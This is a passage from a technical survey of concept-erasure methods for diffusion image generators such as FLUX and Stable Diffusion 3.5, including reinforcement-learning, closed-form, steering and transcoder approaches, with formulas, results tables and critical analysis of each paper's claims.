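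The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much each step may raise the preservation loss. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the method removed 61% of the nudity detections, leaving 236, with an FID of 21.43. The default of 0.05 left 182 detections, and 0.20 left 160 but raised FID to 22.83. Most of the erasure thus did almost no harm to other content, but further erasure did progressively more.

Synonyms remain a weakness in erasing abstract concepts. Erasing concrete things such as soccer resulted in CLIP scores of 12.4 for the erased concept, 18.6 for its synonyms and 26.9 for unrelated concepts. For abstractions such as artistic styles, the scores were 20.6, 24.8 and 25.7, so prompts using synonyms still worked nearly as well as prompts for unrelated concepts.

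### Comparing only the finished images

ESD's loss corrects the network at individual time steps. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, train on the final result instead. Let $\mathcal{F}_\theta(x_0, c)$ be the output of the whole sampling run from noise $x_0$ with prompt $c$. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \in R}\,\big\lVert \mathcal{F}_\theta(x_0, c) - \mathcal{F}_{\theta^*}(x_0, \varnothing)\big\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c \in N}\,\big\lVert \mathcal{F}_\theta(x_0, c) - \mathcal{F}_{\theta^*}(x_0, c)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

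where $R$ contains the concepts to remove and $N$ neutral concepts. A prompt for a removed concept should give whatever the original model draws from the same noise without a prompt. ESD with $\eta = 0$ has the same goal but imposes it at every step. With the new loss, the model can take any path to the final image, so training can make smaller changes along the way.

The derivation starts from the probability $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ that a finished image $x$ shows the concept. Bayes' rule turns minimising this probability into minimising the distance between two distributions of images, one from the edited model with the prompt and one from the original model without it. Zhang and colleagues then treat each sampling run as the centre of a narrow Gaussian, which reduces the distance to a squared difference. The result is an upper bound on the quantity they want to minimise.

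Training has to pass gradients back through every sampling step. Storing all the activations of a 12-billion-parameter network for several steps would take too much memory, so the procedure saves only the latent grid between steps and recomputes the rest as needed. Memory use stays constant as the number of steps increases, but computation still grows. The experiments used FLUX.1 schnell, which can generate an image in four steps.

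The method learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones and sets $\theta = M \odot \theta^*$, which switches off selected neurons and leaves the others unchanged. This works with any kind of attention. But the selected neurons are off for every prompt, so the method needs neurons that matter for the target concept and little else.

Such neurons seem easier to find for some concepts than for others. For five comic-book characters, including Batman and Superman, the detection rate fell from 100% to 10%. For guns, knives and drugs, it fell only to 43%. For five art styles, it fell from 37% to 1%, though the low starting rate again shows how poorly FLUX.1 schnell draws named styles. FID rose from 40.4 to between 41.5 and 44.4. Structural similarity to the original images, which is 1 for identical pictures, was between 0.41 and 0.51. The edited model's pictures are therefore similar in quality to the originals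 but often noticeably different in composition.

### FlowErase-RL: rewarding images without the target

With reinforcement learning, a developer does not have to specify what the network should predict or produce. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses GRPO, an algorithm first developed for language models. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group,

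$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. It then changes the weights so that images with a positive $\hat A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model.

For nudity, the erasure reward is

$$r_{\text{CE}} = s_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,s_{\text{sensitive}} + \mathrm{CLIP}(x, c'),$$

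where an image classifier supplies the first two scores and $c'$ is a rewritten prompt without the target concept. The classifier is not NudeNet, which the researchers kept for evaluation, so training could not simply exploit NudeNet's mistakes. For objects and styles, the reward consists only of $\mathrm{CLIP}(x, c')$. In those cases it measures how well the image fits a prompt without the target and does not check directly whether the target is absent.

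A second reward protects other content. For an unrelated prompt $c$ with a reference image $x_r$, it is

$$r_{\text{NS}} = \mathrm{CLIP}(x, c) - 0.5\,\big(1 - \cos(x, x_r)\big),$$

with the cosine similarity computed from CLIP's image features. Each training batch uses this second reward with probability $\rho$ and the erasure reward otherwise. The procedure keeps a running average of the erasure reward. When the average reaches 0.7, $\rho$ rises by 0.05, and when it drops below 0.4, $\rho$ falls by 0.05.

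These thresholds suit the nudity reward, which can exceed 1, but probably not the object reward. CLIP similarities for FLUX.1 schnell are around 0.31, so unless the reward rescales them, the average never reaches 0.4. The probability $\rho$ would then fall to its minimum and stay there, making the adaptive schedule effectively a fixed mixture.

On FLUX.1 schnell, nudity detections fell 91%, from 602 to 53, and FID improved slightly, from 21.98 to 21.27. The CLIP score on everyday captions also rose, from 31.33 to 32.57, but this increase is weak evidence of better images because training rewards a high CLIP score. When ten object classes were erased one at a time, the erased objects were recognisable at an average of 0.8% of their original rate, and other objects at 98% of theirs.

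In one ablation, the researchers tried to erase "gas pump" with the erasure reward alone, and recognition stayed at 88.8% of the original rate. Adding the preservation reward reduced it to 0.0%, although that reward has nothing to do with gas pumps. Perhaps the erasure reward failed on its own because all eight images for such a prompt contained a pump at first, and GRPO can only reinforce differences among them. It is unclear why the preservation batches would then introduce variation.

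On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method reduced nudity detections from 743 to 29 (96%), but FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38 and the CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35. The method therefore damaged the U-Net far more than the transformer. The paper attributes the damage to the U-Net's smaller size, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

### FlowErase-OPD: twelve experts in one LoRA

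Training FlowErase-RL on several concepts at once lowers image quality. With ten objects, FID rose from 43.55 to 75.07. *FlowErase-OPD*, from the same group, avoids this by training a separate expert for each of twelve concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style and the ten objects. It then trains a single LoRA, the student, to imitate all the experts.

In each round, the student generates an image from a prompt for one concept, and the expert for that concept processes the same intermediate grids. The loss compares the next grid that each would produce, $\mu_\theta$ for the student and $\mu_k$ for expert $k$:

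$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,w_k \sum_t \tfrac12\,\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t) - \mu_k(x_t,t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

A sampling step moves the grid by $\Delta t$ times the velocity, so this amounts to a squared difference between velocities. The distillation is called "on-policy" because the grids come from the student's own runs, so the student learns to correct the states it reaches. ESD also trains on images that the edited model has partly generated, but its target comes from reversing the original model's guidance. FlowErase-OPD instead copies a model that has already lost the concept.

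The original model serves as a thirteenth teacher for everyday captions from MS-COCO, after the researchers removed words that name the targets. Its share of the batches starts at zero, rises to 25% and then varies between 15% and 30%, depending on which concept the student is worst at erasing. Concepts with a higher loss also receive more batches and a larger weight $w_k$. The paper says that this removes the need to tune settings for each concept, but nudity starts with four times the sampling weight and three times the loss weight of the others. Many everyday captions describe people, so the original model could otherwise hold back nudity erasure.

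The table compares the student with FlowErase-RL trained on all the concepts together. The object figures measure recognition relative to the unedited model, and the ablations omit parts of the new method.

| | Nudity detections remaining | Objects still recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowErase-RL, trained jointly | 27.9% | 5.5% | 75.07 |
| Distillation from the experts only | 11.3% | 4.6% | 45.33 |
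| With the original model as a teacher | 32.6% | 5.3% | 41.36 |
| With adaptive weights as well | 11.0% | 0.6% | 42.05 |

The FID in the first row comes from a run on the ten objects. In the nudity test, which uses more images, joint training raised FID from 21.98 to 64.74. Most of the improvement over joint training comes from distillation. The adaptive weights then counteract the original model's effect, which had restored much of the nudity.

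The last row probably combines two models, because no single model in a separate test of training length achieved both headline figures. After 1,000 epochs, 11.0% of nudity detections remained, but objects were still at 5.2%. Objects reached 0.6% only after 4,000 epochs, by which time nudity had risen slightly to 12.8%.

A student model can also be limited by its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers used ESD models as teachers because they lacked the hardware for reinforcement learning. Nudity detections fell from 621 to 357 with the ESD teacher and 356 with the student.

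### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the outputs

UCE's least-squares solution can change both the direction and the length of a layer's outputs. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction carries the concept. Their evidence is a set of sample images for one word. When they halved the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model still generated a cat. A small rotation of the whole layer changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column of the matrix separately ruined the image.

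Their method multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. Let the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ hold the embeddings of the targets, the anchors and the concepts to preserve. The basic version solves

$$\min_{P^{\top}P = I} \lVert P\,W C_1 - W C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert P\,W C_0 - W C_0 \rVert^2 .$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution. The editor forms the matrix $M = W(C_* C_1^{\top} + C_0 C_0^{\top})W^{\top}$, computes its singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and sets $P = UV^{\top}$.

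In the two-dimensional example used for UCE, "Van Gogh" is $(1,0)$, its anchor "art" is $(0,1)$, and "Monet" at $(0.6, 0.8)$ should stay in place. The solution is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} -0.14 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit moves Van Gogh's output to $(-0.14, 0.99)$, close to the old output for "art", but it also moves Monet's to $(0.71, 0.71)$ and that of "art" to $(0.99, 0.14)$, almost exactly Van Gogh's old output. An orthogonal matrix preserves all distances, so it cannot move Van Gogh onto "art" and also keep "art" where it is. Hundreds of dimensions give more room to move a target away from its old output, but the restriction remains. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an erased concept may end up somewhere between its old meaning and the anchor.

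For many targets, the method takes the subspace they span and rotates it away from directions outside the anchors' subspace, instead of matching each target to its own anchor. It still preserves other concepts one vector at a time. When 100 celebrities were erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, this version left 3.4% of the erased faces and 94.4% of the retained faces recognisable, compared with 7.6% and 91.4% for matching individual vectors. The edit took 4.3 seconds on an A100 GPU, while MACE took about 30 minutes and scored 8.0% and 91.6%.

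### Double projections: leaving listed concepts untouched

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* addresses a different weakness of UCE. Least squares minimises total error, so when a target and a preserved concept have similar embeddings, the solution is a compromise between erasing one and preserving the other. The paper proves that moving the target then moves the preserved concept by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction depends on how strongly the two overlap.

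The first projection chooses the anchor. Given a matrix $S$ whose columns are the embeddings of harmless concepts, the anchor is the part of the target $c$ that lies in their span:

$$c^* = S\,(S^{\top}S)^{+}S^{\top}c ,$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse. Since $c^*$ is the closest point to $c$ in that span, the edit has less to change. The second projection restricts the edit to directions that no preserved concept uses. If the columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis of those directions and $x = U^{\top}c$, then

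$$\Delta W = \frac{W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,U^{\top}.$$

Every preserved embedding $p$ has $U^{\top}p = 0$, so $\Delta W\,p = 0$ and the output for $p$ stays exactly the same. The same holds for any linear combination of the preserved embeddings.

With the same anchor and embeddings as before, the formula returns UCE's matrix, because two dimensions are just enough to meet both conditions. The method becomes riskier when a preserved concept lies close to the target. Suppose Monet were at $(0.96, 0.28)$ instead. The only free direction is $(0.28, -0.96)$, and Van Gogh has a component of just 0.28 along it, so the edit has to be large. Monet stays exactly in place and Van Gogh still moves to $(0,1)$, but "art", which is not on the list, moves from $(0,1)$ to $(3.43, -2.43)$. Preserving close neighbours exactly can therefore seriously damage an unlisted concept.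 The paper recommends preserving a short list of relevant concepts, since erasure mainly affects those near the target. It also allows the editor to drop the least important directions of a long list, which gives up some exactness.

### Where a closed-form edit can go in FLUX

A closed-form edit needs a linear layer that processes only text and receives inputs an editor can compute in advance. It does not need cross-attention, although Fan and colleagues argue that the older weight edits cannot be transferred directly to multimodal diffusion transformers because these models lack separate cross-attention layers.

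In FLUX, Sun and colleagues edit "embedding layers" before the first block, following the public code for UCE. These are presumably the layers that convert the encoders' vectors into the transformer's own format. The text vectors there do not yet depend on the image, as in the layer that Kumar and colleagues replace. The double-projection method also targets attention and embedding layers, and it has been tested on FLUX and several versions of Stable Diffusion.

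An edit before the first block also strengthens the guarantee of the double projections. If all the token vectors in a prompt lie in the preserved span and the edit changes nothing else in the network, the edited model produces exactly the same image as before. In a deeper block, a precomputed list would no longer cover the text vectors.

A single embedding may represent a concept poorly because T5's vectors depend on context. Another difficulty is that editing the layer for T5's tokens leaves CLIP's summary vector unchanged, so the method should probably edit both text pathways.

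The FLUX.1 dev samples in Sun and colleagues' main text show Mickey Mouse, Van Gogh's style and Elon Musk removed, while Pikachu, Snoopy, Monet and Picasso remain recognisable. Published results for UCE on FLUX vary. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell by less than one point in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but by more than six in Fan and colleagues'. Such a gap on the same model family suggests that the choice of layers and settings matters. So closed-form edits can transfer to a transformer, although an edit in an unsuitable place can do considerable harm.

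### Cost, number of concepts and side effects

Only rows with the same letter in the last column share a test set-up. A and C both count NudeNet detections in images generated from the I2P prompts, but they use different versions of FLUX. B measures detection of comic-book characters, and D measures whether a face classifier recognizes celebrities.

| Method | Model | Cost | Concepts erased in the test | Target remaining | FID before and after | Set-up |
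|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything | FLUX.1 dev | One LoRA per concept | Nudity | 33% | 21.32 to 21.75 | A |
| EraseAnything++ | FLUX.1 dev | 1,000 steps per concept | Nudity | 30% | 21.32 to 21.67 | A |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | FLUX.1 schnell | Gradients through the whole sampling run | Five characters, averaged | 10% | 40.4 to 44.4 | B |
| FlowErase-RL | FLUX.1 schnell | Eight full images per prompt at each update | Nudity | 9% | 21.98 to 21.27 | C |
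| FlowErase-OPD | FLUX.1 schnell | Twelve FlowErase-RL runs, then distillation | 12 together, nudity shown | 11% | 21.98 to 21.11 | C |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4.3 seconds | 100 celebrities together | 3% | 18.33, against the unedited model's images | D |

The double-projection edit also takes only a few seconds. These edits should take longer on FLUX because its matrices are larger, and Sun and colleagues expect their decomposition to require more computation there. It would still require far less than fine-tuning a network of 12 billion parameters.

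The FID column probably understates the damage to concepts near the target. FlowErase-RL and FlowErase-OPD both use MS-COCO captions for training and for measuring FID, so the test prompts resemble the training prompts. When FlowErase-RL erased five objects together, FID rose only from 43.55 to 50.50 and the CLIP score fell by less than one point, but recognition of the objects it should have kept dropped to 71% of its original level. FlowErase-OPD has no comparable figure because its test erased all ten measured objects.

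## Intervening on internal representations

A developer can also change the vectors that pass through a trained network without changing its weights. Four recent methods do this in MM-DiTs, each at a different point: the text tokens between blocks, the text values inside attention, the network's output velocity, or the layer through which the prompt enters. None requires gradients through the 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1 dev.

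### A steering vector for the text tokens

Li and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". They run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both prompts and record the text vectors that leave block 10 of 24 at time $t = 0.5$. They keep only the tokens that differ between the two prompts. For pair $i$, let $x_i^-$ be the sum of the vectors for the unwanted words and $x_i^+$ the sum for their replacements. The steering vector is

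$$u = \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^+ - x_i^-\big),$$

with a strength $\alpha$ of 70 for celebrities and 40 for styles. During generation, the method adds $u$ to every text token as it leaves each of the blocks 3 to 10, at every sampling step. The image tokens change only through attention.

Steering lowered the celebrity detector's score from 0.602 to 0.020 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.613 to 0.014 on FLUX.1 dev. It lowered the NudeNet score from 0.739 to 0.220 and from 0.359 to 0.023, respectively. Its advantage over negative prompting was clearest on FLUX.1 dev, where negative prompting had failed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, negative prompting had come fairly close to both results.

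The method adds the same vector for every prompt, so it also steers a prompt about a kitchen away from Taylor Swift. This may explain why the celebrity vectors lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.329 to 0.305, while negative prompting lowered it to 0.315. *SHIFT* also steers the text tokens of FLUX.1, but it computes a separate direction for each token and adds a gate that depends on the prompt.

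Li and colleagues tested which blocks should receive the vector. The aesthetic score is a trained predictor's rating of how visually appealing the style images are.

| Blocks that receive the vector | Celebrity score | Gram score for style | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 1 | 6.621 |
| One early block | 0.395 | 0.252 | 6.688 |
| One middle block | 0.625 | 0.541 | 6.635 |
| One late block | 0.686 | 0.882 | 6.613 |
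| Several early blocks | 0.322 | 0.115 | 5.006 |
| Several middle blocks | 0.547 | 0.351 | 6.597 |
| Several late blocks | 0.647 | 0.540 | 6.570 |
| Blocks 3 to 10 | 0.020 | 0.137 | 6.367 |
| Blocks 1 to 10, each with its own vector | 0.029 | 0.158 | 6.177 |

Steering a single block has little effect on celebrities, and Li and colleagues conclude that the steering has to build up over consecutive blocks. Part of this build-up is addition, since a vector added in block 3 is still there in block 10 unless the blocks in between counteract it. Eight additions of length 70 total 560, compared with 70 for a single block, so the settings in the table differ in total strength as well as in number of blocks. Adding a single vector of length 560 at block 3 would separate the two effects. Total strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because steering several late blocks also had little effect.

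Text vectors drift as they pass through the joint attention blocks of an MM-DiT. Yet in the last row, one direction from block 10 worked as well in blocks 3 to 10 as a separate direction for each block. The difference between two concepts' vectors may be more stable than the vectors themselves.

Li and colleagues chose block 10 because their noise test had located the main content in the middle blocks. Vectors from late blocks worked almost as well for celebrities, with a score of 0.025, but much less well for style, with a Gram score of 0.402. Vectors from early blocks lowered the celebrity score to 0.002, but the images looked worse. The middle blocks are a good place to build the vector, though a celebrity's direction can also be found in other blocks.

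### Projecting the concept out of the text values

Steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas projection removes only as much of the concept as each token contains. Suppose the concept lies along the first coordinate of a two-dimensional space, so $(3, 1)$ contains it and $(0, 2)$ does not. Steering by $(-3, 0)$ turns these vectors into $(0, 1)$ and $(-3, 2)$. Projection turns them into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, leaving the unrelated vector unchanged.

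Zhou and colleagues apply a projection to the text values in joint attention. They chose the values because, in a test on FLUX, swapping the values of two prompts turned a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys changed little.

The test consists of sample images for one pair of words, "cat" and "dog", and that choice favours values over keys. Both words would attract attention to much the same part of a picture, so exchanging their keys should have little effect anyway.

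A second experiment is more convincing because it measures erasure directly. Zhou and colleagues removed Snoopy from FLUX by changing different parts of the attention operation. The first column shows the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts, and the other two show the FID between images generated before and after the edit.

| Vectors changed | Snoopy | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | | |
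| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 | 203.95 |

Changing both the text keys and the text values removed barely more of Snoopy than changing the values alone, and it did far more damage to images of other animals. Changing the image values ruined the generated images.

Let $v_i$ be the text value at position $i$ and $\hat v$ the value vector of the target concept. The method replaces $v_i$ with

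$$v_i' = v_i - \delta\,\frac{\hat v^{\top} v_i}{\hat v^{\top}\hat v}\,\hat v, \qquad \delta = \frac{m}{1 + \exp\!\big(-p\,[\cos(\hat v, v_i) - \epsilon_\ell]\big)} .$$

If $\delta = 1$, this is an orthogonal projection that leaves no component along $\hat v$. The second formula makes $\delta$ small for tokens that differ greatly from the target and close to the maximum $m$ for tokens that resemble it. The constant $p$ sets how sharp the transition is. For several targets, the method removes the components of $v_i$ in the subspace spanned by the targets' value vectors.

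The method leaves $1 - \delta$ times the original component. At $m = 5$, a setting Zhou and colleagues show in their examples, the component of a strongly matching token can become nearly −4 times its original value. The method then pushes the token away from the concept, as steering does, but still in proportion to how much of the concept the token originally contained.

Each layer has its own threshold $\epsilon_\ell$, based on how similar target and non-target tokens are to $\hat v$ in that layer. Using a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead raised Snoopy's CLIP score from 20.10 to 24.99 and the FID for dogs from 9.25 to 34.56. Similarity to the target evidently separates Snoopy from other concepts better in some layers than in others.

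The method intervenes only in FLUX's dual-stream blocks, and only during the first 6 of 30 sampling steps. In sample images, starting the intervention after step 6 did not reliably remove Snoopy, while stopping it after step 6 made little difference.

On Stable Diffusion 3, the projection reduced the nudity count from 351 to 60, while EraseAnything reduced it to 40. On FLUX, the count was 146 with the projection and 126 with EraseAnything. The projection preserved other content better. After Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were removed together from FLUX, the FID for dogs was 11.69 with the projection and 61.63 with EraseAnything, and the three characters' CLIP scores were similar for both methods.

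### Correcting the velocity

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE), leave the network's internal vectors unchanged and correct its output. At each step, they compute the velocity for the user's prompt, $v_p$, and for two further prompts, one naming the target and one an anchor. To erase Van Gogh, these are "a painting by Van Gogh" and "a painting". The difference

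$$\Delta = v_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{anchor}}) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c_{\text{target}})$$

points from the target to the anchor. The method then measures how far the user's velocity goes in that direction,

$$q = \frac{v_p \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

and corrects the velocity only if $q$ is below a threshold $\tau \le 0$:

$$\hat v = v_p + \gamma\,(\tau - q)\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

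With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$, the correction removes exactly the part of the velocity that points towards the target. With the default values, $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = -15$, it leaves weak matches unchanged and overcorrects strong ones. If $q = -16$, the correction adds 3, giving $-13$. If $q = -25$, it adds 30, giving $+5$, so the sampler moves towards the anchor.

If the user's prompt is the target prompt itself and the target and anchor velocities have the same length, then $q = -\lVert\Delta\rVert/2$, so the sampler corrects the prompt only while $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is above 30. Once the picture is nearly finished, the target and anchor velocities may no longer differ much, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' observation that the correction becomes negligible in the last steps.

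DVE also avoids the problem that guidance distillation causes for negative prompts, because it measures the concept's component in the guided velocity and adjusts the size of the correction to match.

The next table gives nudity results for FLUX.1 dev on the I2P prompts, with image quality measured on everyday captions.

| Setting | NudeNet detections | CLIP score | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
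| Unedited model | 605 | 30.87 | 21.32 | 5.45 |
| $2\Delta$ added at every step, without the test on $q$ | 22 | 24.83 | 41.54 | |
| $\gamma = 3$, $\tau = 0$ | 52 | 28.60 | 23.66 | |
| $\gamma = 3$, $\tau = -15$ | 146 | 30.04 | 21.70 | 16.37 |
| The same, in the first 8 of 28 steps only | 212 | 30.32 | 22.22 | 8.56 |
| Directions computed in advance | 226 | 29.45 | 25.27 | 5.49 |

Without the test on $q$, the method removes almost all nudity but spoils unrelated images. With the default threshold, it removes much less nudity in order to protect those images. It also triples the time per image because the network runs three times at each step.

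Computing the directions in advance removes almost all of this overhead. For each step, Zhang and colleagues average $\Delta$ over just two sample prompts and reuse the result for every image. The success of this method suggests that part of the direction is the same across images.

An erasure method evidently doesn't have to be designed for flow matching to work on FLUX.1 dev. The DVE paper presents DVE as the first training-free erasure method designed for flow-matching models, but TraSCE, which Jain and colleagues developed on a U-Net, removed more nudity from FLUX.1 dev at about the same FID.

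DVE also erased objects well. When it erased 12 objects one at a time, recognition of the erased object fell from 88.3% to 3.3%, while other objects were still recognised in 86.3% of images. When it erased three objects together, recognition of the others dropped to 71.7%. The style test provides little evidence, because the classifier's top prediction never matched any of the three painters, even in images from the unedited model.

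### Does a straight sampling path help?

Li and colleagues argue that steering benefits from rectified flow. They say the model's features change predictably along a straight path, so a vector from one sampling step works at all the others. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying their projection has a geometric meaning only if the paths are smooth and fairly straight.

This makes some sense because the velocity along a perfectly straight path never changes, so a correction that is right at one step would be right at all of them. But a trained model's paths can bend. And Li and colleagues' vector acts on text tokens inside the network, and those tokens can change from step to step even if the velocity doesn't, because the network also receives the time and an increasingly clear image.

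The experiments show that the directions are fairly stable across timesteps. Li and colleagues also built vectors from early steps ($t$ between 0.1 and 0.3) and late steps (0.7 to 0.9). The celebrity scores were 0.001 with the early vectors and 0.028 with the late ones, compared with 0.020 at $t = 0.5$, although the images changed more than they should have. Zhang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of four runs that started from the same noise, and the differential vectors pointed roughly the same way throughout.

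Both experiments used only rectified flow models, with no curved-path model for comparison, so neither shows that straight paths are the reason. Researchers could test this by building one steering vector from a middle step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and comparing it with separate vectors for each step. If the single vector did much worse than the separate ones in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not in Stable Diffusion 3.5, that would support the argument, although the two models also differ in other ways.

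The claim that DVE requires straight paths is mathematically doubtful. At a given noisy image $x_t$, the noise estimate is $x_t - t\,v$, where $v$ is the velocity. Two prompts' noise estimates therefore differ by $-t\,\Delta$, which lies along the same line as the difference between their velocities, $\Delta$. A network that predicts noise thus also supplies a concept direction, as ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion already assume. The score $q$ would change because the noise estimate and velocity for the user's prompt are different vectors, so the threshold would have to be reset.

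Steering does not depend on rectified flow. Zaleska and colleagues steered self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *RASteer* (2026) steers cross-attention activations. At most, rectified flow's straight path saves the developer from computing a separate steering vector for each step.

### BLOCK: a new layer between the encoder and the network

BLOCK, a method from Kumar and colleagues, replaces two parts of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev. One is the linear layer that converts the text encoder's vectors to the transformer's width, and the other is the small network that processes the prompt's pooled summary vector. Changing only the linear layer did not suppress concepts well enough, which agrees with the evidence from HiRM that the summary vector carries part of a concept.

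The replacement is a transcoder, a network that imitates a layer but represents each input as a combination of a few features. For an input vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The vector $z$ has 16 times as many entries as $x$. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining entry is an active feature, which contributes the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the output.

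Training makes $\hat y$ match the output $y$ of the original layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \tfrac18\,\lVert y - \hat y_{128}\rVert^2 + \tfrac1{32}\,\lVert y - \hat y_{\text{unused}}\rVert^2 ,$$

with each term divided by the variance of $y$. The second term repeats the comparison with 128 active features, and the third uses only features that have long been inactive, so that they do not go to waste. These additions matter mainly for preservation. On Infinity-2B, an image generator that predicts an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, training with the first term alone gave a style unlearning accuracy of 88.6%, but only 59.9% of objects were still recognised. With all three terms, the figures were 86.8% and 90.3%.

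To erase a concept, the editor finds the set $\mathcal A$ of features that its tokens activate and pairs each one with a feature that the empty prompt activates. If feature $i$ has the partner $\pi(i)$, its column becomes

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \leftarrow \frac{z_\varnothing^{(\pi(i))}}{z_c^{(i)} + \varepsilon}\; W_{\text{dec}}^{(\pi(i))},$$

where $z_c$ and $z_\varnothing$ are the feature vectors for the concept and the empty prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The concept's tokens then produce almost exactly the output of the empty prompt.

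Suppose each token activates only two features, and that "Van Gogh" activates feature 1 with strength 2 and feature 2 with strength 1, while the empty prompt activates features 5 and 6 with strength 1 each. Let $w_i$ be the original column of feature $i$. The edit replaces $w_1$ with $\tfrac12 w_5$ and $w_2$ with $w_6$, so "Van Gogh" now gives $2\cdot\tfrac12 w_5 + w_6 = w_5 + w_6$, the output for the empty prompt. But if "Monet" activates feature 2 with strength 1 and feature 3 with strength 2, its output also changes, from $w_2 + 2w_3$ to $w_6 + 2w_3$. The edit is precise only if the two painters share no features in the transcoder.

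Sparse features could also help with T5, which spreads a concept over neighbouring words. In a prompt that names Van Gogh, editing the features his name activates would also affect the trace of him in "house", but only if that trace activates the same features.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* edits FLUX at a similar point, in its embedding layers, and cites the lack of positional information there as an advantage. BLOCK changes the output only for tokens that activate the selected features, whereas a least-squares edit such as UCE must change a matrix that every prompt uses.

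### How well BLOCK works, and what it costs

The table gives results for ten styles and twenty objects, with LLaVA as the classifier. The figures for the unedited models follow from LLaVA's recognition rates.

| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unedited | With BLOCK | FLUX.1 dev, unedited | With BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style unlearning accuracy | 37.9% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| Other styles recognised | 62.1% | 67.3% | 31.8% | 36.1% |
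| Object unlearning accuracy | 5.7% | 68.0% | 4.7% | 93.2% |
| Other objects recognised | 94.3% | 93.0% | 95.3% | 96.6% |

BLOCK removed objects almost completely from FLUX.1 dev, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the erased object was still recognisable in about a third of images. UCE removed more objects from that model but damaged other content more. On the I2P prompts, BLOCK reduced nudity detections for FLUX.1 dev from 605 to 153, close to DVE's 146, and raised FID from 21.32 to 22.78.

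Other styles were recognised slightly more often after the edit. Removing one style should not make the others clearer, so gaps of four or five points in this test may be due to chance or to differences between the sets of images. Similarly small gaps between methods are just as uncertain, such as the one between EraseAnything (65.3%) and BLOCK (68.0%) for objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

A transcoder is also less effective on concepts missing from its training data. Kumar and colleagues trained one on five of the ten styles. Unlearning accuracy was 71.2% for those five and 52.6% for the other five. The unedited model already scores about 38% on all ten. This is a drawback if a painter asks for their style to be removed after the transcoder has been trained.

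Removing further concepts is otherwise easy. Each removal redirects a few more features, so removing ten concepts one after another gives the same model as removing them together. But UCE and LocoEdit deteriorate with repeated edits, because each edit starts from weights that the previous one changed.

Training the transcoders takes about 101 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 90 minutes for FLUX.1 dev, and is needed only once per model. The training data come from the text encoder and the original layer, so training doesn't require running the large network. Removing a concept then takes about one second. The transcoders add 0.60 seconds per image on the first model and 0.43 on the second, and use about 2 GB of additional memory on either.

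### What survives when the weights are public

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out steering, value projection or DVE. *RASteer* treats this as a benefit and describes its edits as "reversible and composable".

Li and colleagues' method uses the same vector for every prompt, image and step, so a developer could store it in the model files as an added constant in each of the eight blocks. This would make the method look more permanent, but a user could still set the constants to zero.

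Someone with full access to the model can remove BLOCK if they also have the original layers, although Kumar and colleagues say that full access is not enough. Deleting the transcoders alone would break the model, but replacing them with the original layers restores it exactly, because BLOCK leaves all the other weights unchanged. Those layers are already public for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev.

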